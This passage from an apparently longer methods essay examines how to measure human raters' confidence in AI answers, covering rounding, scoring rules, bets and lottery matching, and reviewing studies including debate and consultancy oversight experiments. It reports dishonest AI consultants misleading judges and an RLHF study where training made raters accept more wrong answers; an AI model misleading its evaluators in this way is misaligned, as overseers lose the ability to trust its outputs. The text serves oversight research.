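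This makes a single report hard to interpret. A rater who types 50 may be rounding to the nearest 1, 10 or 50 points. Manski and Molinari propose inferring how she rounds from her answers to other questions. If she has typed 37 and 82 elsewhere, her 50 is probably precise, but if all her answers are 0, 50 or 100, it could stand for anything from 25 to 75. They then treat each report as an interval. For a rater who always answers in tens, a rise from 50 to 80 means her credence rose by 0.2 to 0.4, or by 0.90 to 1.94 in log-odds.

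Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, followed the same survey from 2002 to 2014 and found that people's rounding patterns were quite stable over time. About half gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. This helps when measuring shifts in log-odds, because a one-point change near the ends of the scale is a larger change in log-odds than a one-point change in the middle. Respondents also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5, which suggests that some of them were thinking in quarters. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore infer each person's rounding separately for different parts of the scale and for different subjects, such as health and personal finances, before replacing the reports with intervals.

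An answer of 50 can also mean "I have no idea," which no interval captures. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) examined surveys that asked people for the probabilities of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and received a surprising number of 50s. They concluded that some people were using "fifty-fifty" to say that they had no idea. In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, De Bruin and colleagues (2000) also describe people who write "50" to mean the phrase "fifty-fifty chance" rather than the number. A few such answers can distort an average considerably. If 100 raters would all, when pressed, assign a credence of 0.1 to a wrong answer, but 20 of them type 50 because they know nothing about the subject, the average report is 0.18.

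The ambiguity is worse when a study measures a shift in credence, because raters are most likely to have no idea at the start. Suppose a rater sees a chatbot's answer to a chemistry question, without an explanation. She believes that chatbots get most such questions right, so her credence in the answer is 0.8, but she knows no chemistry and types 50 to mean "no idea". She then reads the explanation, finds nothing wrong with it and types 80. Her report has risen by 30 points, although her credence may not have changed.

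Fischhoff and De Bruin found that the excess of 50s vanished when people chose from a list of explicit options instead of writing in a number. Sliders also help, but *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use*, which used a slider, still found answers bunched at 0, 50 and 100. Some of that bunching may reflect what people really believe, since they often know whether they will see a dentist this year. Removing the excess of 50s also doesn't prove that the remaining answers are credences, because people with no idea still have to choose something. A separate "no idea" button would at least let the experimenter identify those people.

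### What raters think language models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Each participant judged 40 answers for a flat fee. Some judged multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, on subjects from high-school to professional level. Others judged GPT-4o mini's short answers to trivia questions. These models date from 2022 to 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

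The experimenters compared the participants' probabilities with the models' own. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to each letter from A to D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants never saw these numbers. In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the question, the answer and the model's ordinary explanation.

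Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They measured calibration by sorting the reports into bins and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of this gap, weighted by the number of reports in each bin.

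| Model | AUC, raters | AUC, model | Calibration error, raters | Calibration error, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

In the bell-curve model from the previous section, the participants' AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60 correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the models' AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 to a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.1. The participants could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whereas the models' probabilities separated them moderately well. Model probabilities are still far from perfect by this measure. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the average AUC in the literature at about 0.71, and calculates that cutting the error rate of a model at this level from 25% to 5% would require withholding about half of its correct answers.

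Part of the gap between people and models could come from the scale. A model's probability has many decimal places, while people give the same round number to many answers, and in calculating AUC a tie usually counts as only half a correct ranking. Suppose a rater discriminated as well as the models (d′ = 0.95) but reported only "high" or "low". Her AUC would be 0.68 if she split the answers evenly, still well above what the participants achieved, and 0.60 if she called 85% of them "high". The participants favoured high numbers but used more than two ratings, so coarse reporting may explain some of the gap, though probably not most of it.

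The participants had only the text to go on, and most lacked the knowledge to check it, so this is also not quite a comparison of people with models. On the multiple-choice questions, they then chose an answer themselves and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were not significantly better at discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. A low AUC therefore shows that the explanations did not convey the information in the models' probabilities, whether or not a specialist could have spotted the errors.

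### Longer explanations and hedged ones

In a second experiment, 179 participants saw responses in nine styles. Each style combined low, medium or high certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

Participants gave higher probabilities to answers that sounded more certain and to answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell which answers were correct. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues report a *Bayes factor* of 0.23 for this difference, so the data were about four times as probable if length had no effect on AUC as if it had one. Longer explanations thus raised raters' credence in right and wrong answers alike, as the persuasive style did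 in the earlier example.

AUCs were low in this experiment partly because the experimenters varied the expressed certainty independently of how likely the model was to be right. They then simulated a match between the two by keeping only the reports in which the wording agreed with the model's own probability. AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models. The experimenters chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high certainty to give good results on the same data, but for GPT-3.5 the average AUC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

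### Were the raters overconfident?

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimate how accurate language models are. But they chose the questions so that the models' probabilities would be spread roughly evenly from low to high. Since the models were usually confident and fairly often right, this selection included an unusually large share of questions the models got wrong. A rater who correctly reported a model's usual accuracy every time would therefore have looked overconfident.

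The paper gives each model's accuracy on the larger set from which the questions came, so we can check how much this matters. It doesn't state participants' average confidence, but two of its error measures put limits on it. Calibration error counts the gaps between confidence and accuracy in both overconfident and underconfident bins. *Overconfidence error* counts only the overconfident bins, and multiplies each gap by the bin's average confidence, which is at most 1. For GPT-3.5, overconfidence error was 0.220, so overconfident bins contributed at least 0.220 of the 0.264 calibration error, and underconfident bins at most the remaining 0.044. Average confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by at least 18 percentage points (0.220 − 0.044) and at most 26 (the full calibration error).

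| Model | Accuracy on chosen questions | Accuracy on larger set | Difference | Excess of raters' average confidence over accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 63% | 8 points | 18 to 26 points |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 51% | 1 point | 17 to 29 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 85% | 22 points | 0 to 17 points |

For the two older models, the choice of questions explains less than half of the overestimation. The multiple-choice questions that participants received were slightly harder still, with model accuracy of 52% and 47%, but a rater who expected the usual accuracy would still have been only 11 and 4 points too high. Participants overestimated both models on this kind of question.

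For GPT-4o mini, by contrast, participants' average confidence was at most about 80%, which is lower than the model's accuracy on the larger set of trivia questions. They may have been overconfident about the questions they saw only because those questions were unusually hard for the model. If the experimenters had drawn the questions at random, the same average confidence would have counted as underconfidence.

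Even the multiple-choice result depends on what kind of questions the raters thought they were judging. Nobody told them how accurate the models were, and many of the questions came from professional and graduate examinations. Someone who had used a chatbot mainly for easier questions might reasonably have expected it to do better. Raters with the same expectations would look underconfident about a newer model that answered 90% correctly.

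This objection applies less to the discrimination result, because AUC doesn't depend on the share of correct answers. On the larger sets, the models' AUCs were 0.78, 0.73 and 0.85, so the even spread did little, if anything, to inflate the models' result.

### Judges of debates

People also give probabilities in research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a *debate*, two experts argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less decides between them. In a *consultancy*, which debate is usually compared with, the judge questions one expert, who argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

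In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. In each round, the judge divided 100% probability between two answers. This avoids the ambiguous 50, because exactly one answer was correct and the judge started with no information about which. As expected, judges began between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

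Most of the experts were people, many from a university debating team, but in other sessions they were GPT-4. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. An on-screen chart showed judges the score they would get if either answer were correct. They competed on a leaderboard, but their pay did not depend on their score.

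Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Their calibration error was 0.11 in human debates and 0.16 to 0.17 in the other three settings. Some of this error is due to chance because there were so few sessions. Even perfectly calibrated judges would show an average error of about 0.06 over the 154 judgments from human debates and about 0.07 over the 96 from human consultancies, assuming the judgments were spread evenly between 50% and 100%. In every setting, judges were overconfident when they assigned an answer a probability above 90%. In human debates, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were correct 88% of the time.

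These confident errors strongly affect the average shift. Michael and colleagues measured how much judges learned by the change in the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, which is the fall in their log penalty in bits. A judge who moves from 50% to certainty in the correct answer gains 1 bit, but one who moves from 50% to 99% on the wrong answer loses 5.6. On average, judges gained 0.09 bits per round in human debates and only 0.01 in human consultancies, even though they usually finished a consultancy favoring the correct answer. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown how badly the dishonest consultants, who deceived the judges 40% of the time, damaged the judges' credences.

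*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human experts with language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, and limited judges to confidences between 5% and 95%. Judges were correct 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. With debate, they had lower Brier penalties but were underconfident. In one form of debate, the 65% of judgments with confidence of at least 75% were correct 94% of the time. If overall accuracy was 88%, the judgments with confidence below 75% were still correct about 77% of the time.

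The limits at 5% and 95% keep the average log penalty finite, and they rule out the most extreme claims, which Michael and colleagues' judges made too often. But they conceal large shifts. A judge whose credence rose from 0.9 to 0.99 could report only a rise from 90% to 95%, which adds 0.75 to the log-odds instead of 2.40. A judge who was certain and always right would look 5 points underconfident. The limits can't explain the underconfidence of judges who reported less than 75%, since they could have reported higher numbers.

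The stories in these two experiments gave judges little reason to favour either answer beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had views. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, and had GPT-4o argue about factual claims on topics such as how well cloth masks work. Before and after each session, judges marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

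Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with a single consultant. When the consultant argued for a false position against a judge who had started out right, the judge ended up wrong in about half of 140 sessions. The Brier penalty for the final reports was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Judges who had talked to a consultant therefore did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Judges in both settings were overconfident, especially when they reported credences above 80%.

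However, the response scale makes these figures hard to interpret. Suppose a judge marks a claim true and gives a confidence of 30. If 30 is the percentage probability that her verdict is right, she should have marked the claim false. But she may mean that she is only slightly more confident than if she were guessing. If 0 stands for a guess and 100 for certainty, her 30 corresponds to a credence of 0.65.

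Rahman and colleagues' results favour the second reading. For each level of initial confidence, they report the judges' final accuracy and how often right and wrong verdicts changed. From these figures we can calculate that verdicts with an initial confidence of 40 or less were right about 57% of the time before debates and 49% before consultancies. If the judges had meant these numbers as probabilities and been well calibrated, no more than 40% would have been right. Many of them seem to have used the lower part of the scale for guesses. A Brier penalty that treats their numbers as probabilities penalises them for correct guesses, so it may overstate how inaccurate their credences were.

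The same doubt affects the measured shift towards the truth. Judges with mainstream views moved 15.3 points towards it after debates and 12.6 points away from it after consultancies. If the measure counts confidence in a wrong verdict as negative, and if 0 meant a guess, a point is worth only half a percentage point of probability. Either reading gives the same direction for each shift but a different size in probability. A scale that started at 50, with 50 labelled as a guess, would have removed the doubt.

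### Does rating an answer change the judgment?

A confidence scale may also affect the credence it is supposed to measure. A rater who has to give a number may read the answer more carefully, and once she has given the number, she may be reluctant to change it.

In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave the probability that the model was right immediately before choosing their own answer. Someone who has just given the model a 90% chance of being right may feel bound to agree with it, which could have contributed to the 82% rate of agreement. But everyone gave a rating, so there is no way to tell how often they would have agreed without giving one.

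In Michael and colleagues' debates, reporting a credence could also change the judge's later credences, because the debaters saw her probabilities after every round and could adapt their arguments to them. For example, if she reported 85% for the wrong answer, the honest debater learned that better evidence was needed.

Rahman and colleagues collected a first rating in both debates and consultancies. If naming a number makes judges slower to change their minds, and this effect is equally large in both settings, the comparison between the two is still sound, but each measured shift is smaller than it would be for a reader who never gave a first rating.

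An experimenter could test for this by asking a random half of the raters for a first rating and all of them for a final one. Any difference between the two halves' average final ratings would be an effect of giving the first rating. The effect of giving the final rating is harder to detect, because raters who never give a rating can be compared with the others only by their verdicts.

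## Bets and scoring rules

Bets and scoring rules tie a rater's pay to the credence she reports, so she can expect to earn less if she misstates it. Without them, a rater whose credence is 60% loses nothing by setting a confidence slider to 80%. Ramsey (1931) argued in *Truth and probability* that the odds a person will accept on a bet measure her degree of belief, and Bruno de Finetti developed a similar view in the same period.

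Suppose an experimenter sells tickets that pay $1 if a chatbot's answer to a tax question is correct and nothing if it isn't. To a rater with a credence of 0.8, a ticket is worth 80 cents on average, so she should buy at any lower price and refuse at any higher one. Each offer is an accept-or-reject judgment with a known threshold. At 75 cents, she gains 25 cents if the answer is correct and loses 75 if it isn't, so she should buy only if her credence is above 0.75. By offering tickets at many prices, the experimenter can place her credence between two neighbouring thresholds.

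De Finetti pointed out that a person's prices must also be consistent with each other. If the rater would pay 80 cents for a ticket on "correct" and 30 cents for a ticket on "incorrect", the experimenter can sell her both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so she loses 10 cents whether or not the answer is correct. To avoid such losses, she must set prices that sum to $1, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes sum to 1.

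This way of measuring credence assumes that the rater values each cent equally, whether she is winning or losing. Ramsey avoided this assumption by measuring stakes in units of value. *The Next Swan*, an essay on his work, describes value as how much a person prefers one outcome to another. Experimenters, however, have to pay in money. They also can't ask the rater to name her price and then charge it, because she would name less than 80 cents in the hope of a bargain.

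### The quadratic rule

A *scoring rule* avoids the bargaining by fixing the rater's pay from her report and the answer key. It is *proper* if a person who maximises expected pay does best by reporting her true credence. The *quadratic rule* pays a rater who reports r

1 − (1 − r)² if the answer is correct, and 1 − r² if it is incorrect.

In other words, it pays $1 minus the Brier penalty on "correct". If her credence is p, her expected pay is

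p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when r = p. A rater with a credence of 0.8 expects 84 cents if she reports 0.8, 83 cents if she reports 0.7 and 80 cents if she reports 1, so a small misstatement costs her very little.

A simpler rule, which pays r dollars if the answer is correct and 1 − r dollars if it isn't, rewards raters for exaggerating. If a rater's credence is p and she reports r, her expected pay is 1 − p + r(2p − 1), which rises with r whenever p is above 0.5. She therefore does best by reporting 1, whether her credence is 0.55 or 0.95.

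The two rules give raters different incentives because tickets are priced differently under each. Under the quadratic rule, a rater who raises her report from r by a small amount d gains 2(1 − r)d if the answer is correct and loses 2rd if it isn't. This is the same as buying 2d tickets at a price of r. As she raises her report from zero, she buys tickets at rising prices, and she should stop when the price reaches her credence. Under the simpler rule, every ticket costs 50 cents, so a rater whose credence is above 50% should keep buying until her report reaches 100%.

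### The logarithmic rule

The *logarithmic rule* pays a + ln(r) if the answer is correct and a + ln(1 − r) if it isn't, where a is a constant that keeps the pay from going negative. As r rises, expected pay changes at the rate p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, so this rule is proper too. If the rater misstates her credence, her expected pay falls by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of her credence p from her report r.

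The logarithmic rule gives raters much more reason than the quadratic rule to be careful near the ends of the scale, where small changes in probability are large changes in log-odds. Under the quadratic rule, a rater with a credence of 0.9 who reports 0.99 lowers their expected score by 0.008, slightly less than the 0.010 that a rater with a credence of 0.8 loses by reporting 0.7. Under the logarithmic rule, the same misreports lower the expected score by 0.144 and 0.026, respectively.

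However, a rater who reports 100% for a wrong answer would owe an infinite sum, which no constant can offset, so an experimenter who pays real money has to restrict the reports. If raters may report only from 1% to 99%, the constant a is 4.61 and the highest possible payment is 4.60. A rater who always reports 50% then earns 85% of the maximum, compared with 75% under the quadratic rule.

Raters can save effort by not reading the answers they judge. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models an expert who predicts whether a biased coin will land heads and can first make practice flips at a fixed cost each. Every proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting her true estimate, but some give her more reason than others to keep flipping.

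Suppose a rater starts with a credence of 0.5, and careful reading would move it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The table shows her expected pay under three rules, each scaled to pay from $0 to $1.

| Rule | Without reading | After reading | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, reports from 1% to 99% | $0.85 | $0.93 | $0.08 |
| Quadratic | $0.75 | $0.91 | $0.16 |
| $1 for a right verdict, otherwise nothing | $0.50 | $0.90 | $0.40 |

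The plain bet on a verdict gives the rater by far the most reason to read carefully. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Hartline, Li and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion more generally. When there is a single quantity to report, a simple two-way bet is the rule that best rewards a person for gathering information and reporting it truthfully. But such a bet reveals only which side of a threshold the rater's credence is on. She has no incentive to misreport her exact credence, but also none to work it out. An experimenter who wants both careful reading and precise credences has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

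### Risk aversion

So far we have assumed that the rater maximises her expected pay. But most people are at least somewhat *risk-averse*, meaning they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout. Economists explain this by supposing that the more money a person has, the less an extra dollar is worth to her.

A risk-averse rater doesn't report her credence under the quadratic rule. If her credence is above 0.5, a truthful report makes her better off when the answer is correct than when it is incorrect, and she would like to even out the two outcomes. Her best report satisfies

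r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (value of an extra dollar if the answer is correct)/(its value if the answer is incorrect).

For any report above 0.5, the last fraction is less than 1, which pulls the report towards 0.5. By the same reasoning, the report is pulled up when the credence is below 0.5.

For example, suppose the rater has *logarithmic utility*, so that doubling her money is always worth the same to her. If the most she can earn is $1 and she ignores any other money she has, she reports 0.695 when her credence is 0.8. If she also counts $10 she already has, she reports 0.79. In both cases, she reports 0.5 when her credence is 0.5. In the tax case, the rater who ignores her other money would therefore report a rise from 0.5 to 0.695 instead of 0.8. The experimenter would underestimate how far the wrong answer misled her, measuring a shift in log-odds of 0.82 instead of 1.39.

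### Paying in chances of a prize

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids the problem by paying each rater one of two fixed amounts. The experimenter calculates a penalty for the rater's report, draws a random number, and pays the larger amount if the penalty is smaller than the number and the smaller amount otherwise.

Suppose the rule uses the Brier penalty and a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A rater who reports 0.8 has a penalty of 0.04 if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it isn't, so her chance of the larger prize is 96% or 36%. If her credence is also 0.8, her overall chance is 84%, which matches her expected pay of 84 cents under the quadratic rule. The formula is the same under both rules, so her chance is highest when she reports her true credence.

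She will receive one of the same two amounts whatever she reports, so she can't even out her income. Her report affects only her chance of getting the larger amount. She should want that chance to be as high as possible whether she is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking, so her attitude to risk no longer affects her best report. Hossain and Okui note that the rule can work even for people who don't maximise expected utility.

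Small misreports still matter as little as before, though. When her credence is 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers her chance of the prize only from 84% to 83%. The method is also harder to explain than a bet. In experiments with known probabilities, Hossain and Okui obtained more accurate reports with this rule than with the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) confirmed this result in *Replication*, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found in *Belief Elicitation* that raters often reported falsely when they had full information on the incentives.

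### Matching the answer against a lottery

In a different method, the rater compares a bet on the answer with a lottery whose odds she knows. The economist Edi Karni analysed a version of this method in 2009. The rater states the probability r at which she would be indifferent between a lottery that pays a prize with probability r and a bet that pays the same prize if the answer is correct. The experimenter then draws a number x uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If x is below r, the rater gets the bet. Otherwise she gets a lottery that pays the prize with probability x.

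Suppose her credence is 0.8. If she reports 0.9 and the draw is 0.85, she is left with a bet that she thinks has an 80% chance, when she could have had a lottery with an 85% chance. If she reports 0.7 and the draw is 0.75, she gets a 75% lottery instead of her 80% bet. Her overall chance of winning is

rp + (1 − r²)/2,

which is highest at r = p. Since she again wins either the prize or nothing, risk aversion doesn't matter. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe a common way to run the method, in which the person chooses between the bet and a series of lotteries and the experimenter carries out one of her choices at random.

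The method still assumes that the rater values a bet on an answer the same as a lottery whose stated odds match her own estimate that the answer is right. But many people prefer known odds, a tendency economists call *ambiguity aversion*. A rater may think the tax answer has a 50% chance of being right, but still prefer a lottery with a 45% chance of winning to a bet on the answer.

Suppose a rater values any bet on an answer about tax law as if her chance of winning were 0.1 lower than her credence. Before reading the answer, her credence is 0.5 and she reports 0.4. If reading it raises her credence to 0.8 and her discount stays the same, she reports 0.7, and the reported shift of 0.3 matches the shift in her credence. But a fluent explanation may also make her more comfortable with the subject. If her discount shrinks to 0.02, she reports 0.78. The reported shift is then 0.38, or 1.67 in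 log-odds, and part of it reflects her greater comfort with betting on tax law rather than a change in her credence.

An experimenter can check for this by also asking which lottery is as good as a bet that the answer is *incorrect*. Before reading, this rater would report 0.4 for both bets, and her discounting would show because the reports sum to 0.8 instead of 1. If she discounts both bets equally, adding half of the shortfall to each report recovers her credences.

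Ambiguity aversion can also affect the prize-chance method, but differently. Suppose a rater has a range of credences from 0.4 to 0.7, instead of a single one, and judges each option by its worst case. In the lottery-matching method, she values the bet on "correct" at 0.4 and reports that. In the prize-chance method, she reports 0.5, because this guarantees her a 75% chance of the prize whether or not the answer is correct. She can therefore appear to doubt the answer under the first method and to be undecided under the second.

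### What Wen and colleagues paid for

In their RLHF experiment, Wen and colleagues paid raters by a rule that isn't proper. Raters who judged programs could call a program right or wrong with 100% or 75% confidence, or say they were unsure. The table gives the payments, where p is the rater's credence that her verdict is right. The last two columns give the quadratic rule for comparison, scaled to the same range of $1 to $9.

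| Report | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay | Quadratic, if right | Quadratic, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8p | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2p | $8.50 | $4.50 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 | $7 | $7 |

A rater who chooses the likelier verdict always has a p of at least 0.5. At 0.5, her expected payment is $5 if she claims full confidence, $3 if she claims 75% and $2 if she says she is unsure. The advantage of claiming full confidence grows as p rises, and it is the best choice at any p above 1/6. Even strong risk aversion need not change this. At p = 0.5, a rater with logarithmic utility who considers only this payment would value claiming full confidence as highly as a sure $3, and claiming 75% as highly as a sure $2.83.

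Under the scaled quadratic rule, a rater would do best to say "unsure" for a p below 0.625, "75%" from there to 0.875, and "100%" above that. But she would earn $7 for every program she didn't read. Wen and colleagues write that they deliberately discouraged raters from choosing 50%, and their rule does this well. Careful testing that raised p from 0.5 to 0.9 would add $3.20 to a rater's expected pay under their rule, compared with $1.20 under the quadratic one. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that their rule "is not a proper scoring rule", so they are cautious about reading the ratings as probabilities.

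On the reading task, raters earned $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50 otherwise, regardless of the confidence they reported. This gave them a reason to pick the more likely answer, but no reason to choose between 75% and 100% confidence. A guess earned $2.25 on average, and "unsure" presumably earned $1.50, since it isn't a correct answer.

After RLHF, raters on the reading task labelled more of the wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mainly in wrong programs labelled correct with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues, who call these results preliminary, suggest that the programming raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare a program free of bugs.

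The pay rules can't easily explain this difference, since they encouraged the opposite. Programming raters had a strong financial reason to claim 100%, while reading raters had none. A programming rater with a credence of 0.75 who ticked "75%" gave up half of her expected pay ($3.50 instead of $7). She may have taken the label literally, been unusually averse to risk or not calculated her expected pay. The 75% labels therefore suggest real doubt. The 100% labels on programs are less informative, because a rater with a credence of 0.55 who wanted to maximise her expected pay would also have chosen 100%.

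In a further test on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were correct according to the answer key, instead of answers that a stand-in for human judgment rated highly. On the reading task, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure". On the programming task, raters became more confident and better calibrated. False positive rates rose much less than under the original training.

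### Betting on one's own verdict

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw a question, an AI system's answer and a confidence figure for the answer. They judged whether the answer was correct, bet between 0 and 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they had won. The researchers preferred bets to confidence ratings because they wanted participants to think hard, and because what people report can differ from what they do.

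The simulated AI answered questions about invented places and events, because participants in an earlier version with real trivia had looked up the answers to win more money. On ordinary questions, it was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence fell between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Every answer with a stated confidence above 55% was therefore right and every one below 45% was wrong, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call these answers calibrated. A participant who had learned the pattern could have judged about 91% of the answers correctly.

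A control group saw 60 ordinary questions. Another group saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the AI got wrong with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more ordinary ones. The control group bet 7 cents on average and was right 89% of the time. The group that saw the confident errors bet 5 cents and was right 78% of the time. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared each participant's bets before and after the errors and estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. Seeing five correct answers with low stated confidence reduced bets by less.

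To convert the bets into credences, we need to know what participants lost when they were wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues write that gains and losses were equal, so a winning bet of 8 cents added 8 cents and a losing one took away 8. If a participant's credence in her verdict is p, a bet of b cents earns (2p − 1)b on average. Someone who maximises expected pay should bet all 10 cents whenever p is above 0.5 and can bet any amount when p is exactly 0.5. As with the rule that sold every ticket for 50 cents, the odds never get worse as the bet grows, so she has no financial reason to bet 7 cents instead of 10.

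Some participants seem to have played this way. In the records that Dhuliawala and colleagues released, one person bet the full 10 cents on 49 of the last 50 questions, and another switched between 10 cents and nothing for much of the session. An average bet of 7 cents could therefore come from people who usually bet 7 cents or from people who bet 10 cents 70% of the time and nothing otherwise. No balance in the records is below zero, which suggests that a participant with nothing left could bet without risking anything.

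Risk aversion could explain intermediate bets. A participant with logarithmic utility and wealth W does best to bet W(2p − 1), so her bet implies a credence of

p = (1 + b/W)/2.

We don't know what she counts as her wealth, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Wealth she has in mind | Credence implied by 7 cents | Credence implied by 5 cents | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
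| 20 cents | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.22 |
| $1 | 0.535 | 0.525 | 0.04 |

If participants thought only about the 10 cents in front of them, both groups were slightly underconfident, since their verdicts were right 89% and 78% of the time. If they had 20 cents in mind, they were severely underconfident. We can't tell from the bets alone which amount they had in mind.

The formula also implies that bets rise with wealth. A participant whose credence is always 0.55 would bet 2 cents when she has 20 cents and 7 cents when she has 70. The control group's bets rose early in the session, while its winnings were growing. Participants who saw confident errors tended to lose money on them, and might have bet less afterwards even if their credences had stayed the same. Their accuracy also fell, so they plausibly became less sure of their verdicts, but the fall in bets may partly reflect their losses.

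Dhuliawala and colleagues use the size of the bet as a proxy for trust in the AI. But participants bet on their own verdicts, and a person can bet heavily that the AI is wrong. For a participant with 10 cents, a 7-cent bet on "correct" implies a credence of 0.85 in the answer, while a 7-cent bet on "incorrect" implies 0.15. Averaging the bets alone hides this difference, as would averaging confidence ratings from 50 to 100.

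### Paying for a verdict and a confidence report

Many experiments pay raters both for choosing correctly and for stating how sure they are. Each payment may create the right incentive by itself but still distort the incentive created by the other.

The simplest distortion is hedging. Suppose a rater accepts the tax answer, earns $1 if it is correct, and also earns up to $1 for her confidence report under the quadratic rule. If the answer is wrong, she loses the first $1 but earns more from a lower report, so reporting a lower credence works as insurance. With a credence of 0.8 and logarithmic utility, and considering only money from the experiment, she would report 0.59, compared with 0.695 if she were paid only for the report. Pęski and Stewart cite evidence from Blanco and colleagues (2010) that some people do hedge when paid for both a choice and a belief. Paying for only one of the two,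 picked at random, removes the opportunity to hedge.

Random payment doesn't remove every distortion, because the rater's choice can affect what the confidence question is about. Pęski and Stewart give the example of a person who answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that her answer is right. Suppose she gives answers A and B a credence of 0.5 each and is certain that C is wrong. She earns $1 for a right answer and up to $3 for her confidence report under the quadratic rule. If she picks A and reports 0.5, she expects to earn $0.50 + $2.25 = $2.75. If she picks C and reports 0, she is certain to earn $3. An experimenter who took her choice as sincere would wrongly conclude that she believed C.

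Lottery matching solves this problem. A person who reports honestly wins the prize with probability (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p, the probability that her choice is right. Her chance of the prize is 62.5% if she picks A and 50% if she picks C, so A is the better choice for both payments. Pęski and Stewart prove that this works whenever the question is suitably *aligned* with the payment for the choice. It is aligned here because the probability of being right is also her expected pay for the choice. The experimenter can then honestly tell raters that they will earn the most by choosing as they think best and reporting what they believe.

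If a rater judges a series of answers and earns a fixed sum for each right verdict, an experimenter can also pay her to report truthfully how many she expects to have got right, or how much she thinks she improved from the first half to the second, without affecting her verdicts. But Pęski and Stewart show that any payment rule that rewards her for truthfully reporting the probability that she got more than, say, 80% right will, under some beliefs, give her a reason to change her verdicts.

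Even lottery matching can change raters' verdicts when the stakes for accepting and rejecting differ. Suppose a rater gains $1 by accepting a correct answer, loses $3 by accepting a wrong one and gets nothing for rejecting, so her acceptance threshold is 0.75. The experimenter also offers a $1 prize, through lottery matching, for stating the probability that her verdict is right. If her credence in the answer is p, accepting instead of rejecting changes her expected pay for the verdict by 4p − 3 dollars and her expected pay for the confidence report by p − 0.5 dollars. The sum is positive when p is above 0.70, so the confidence payment lowers her threshold to 0.70, and she will accept some wrong answers she would otherwise have rejected. The experimenter can avoid this by asking for the probability that the answer is correct instead of the probability that her verdict is right. Her pay for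 the report then doesn't depend on whether she accepts, and her threshold stays at 0.75.

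## Whether paying raters improves their reports

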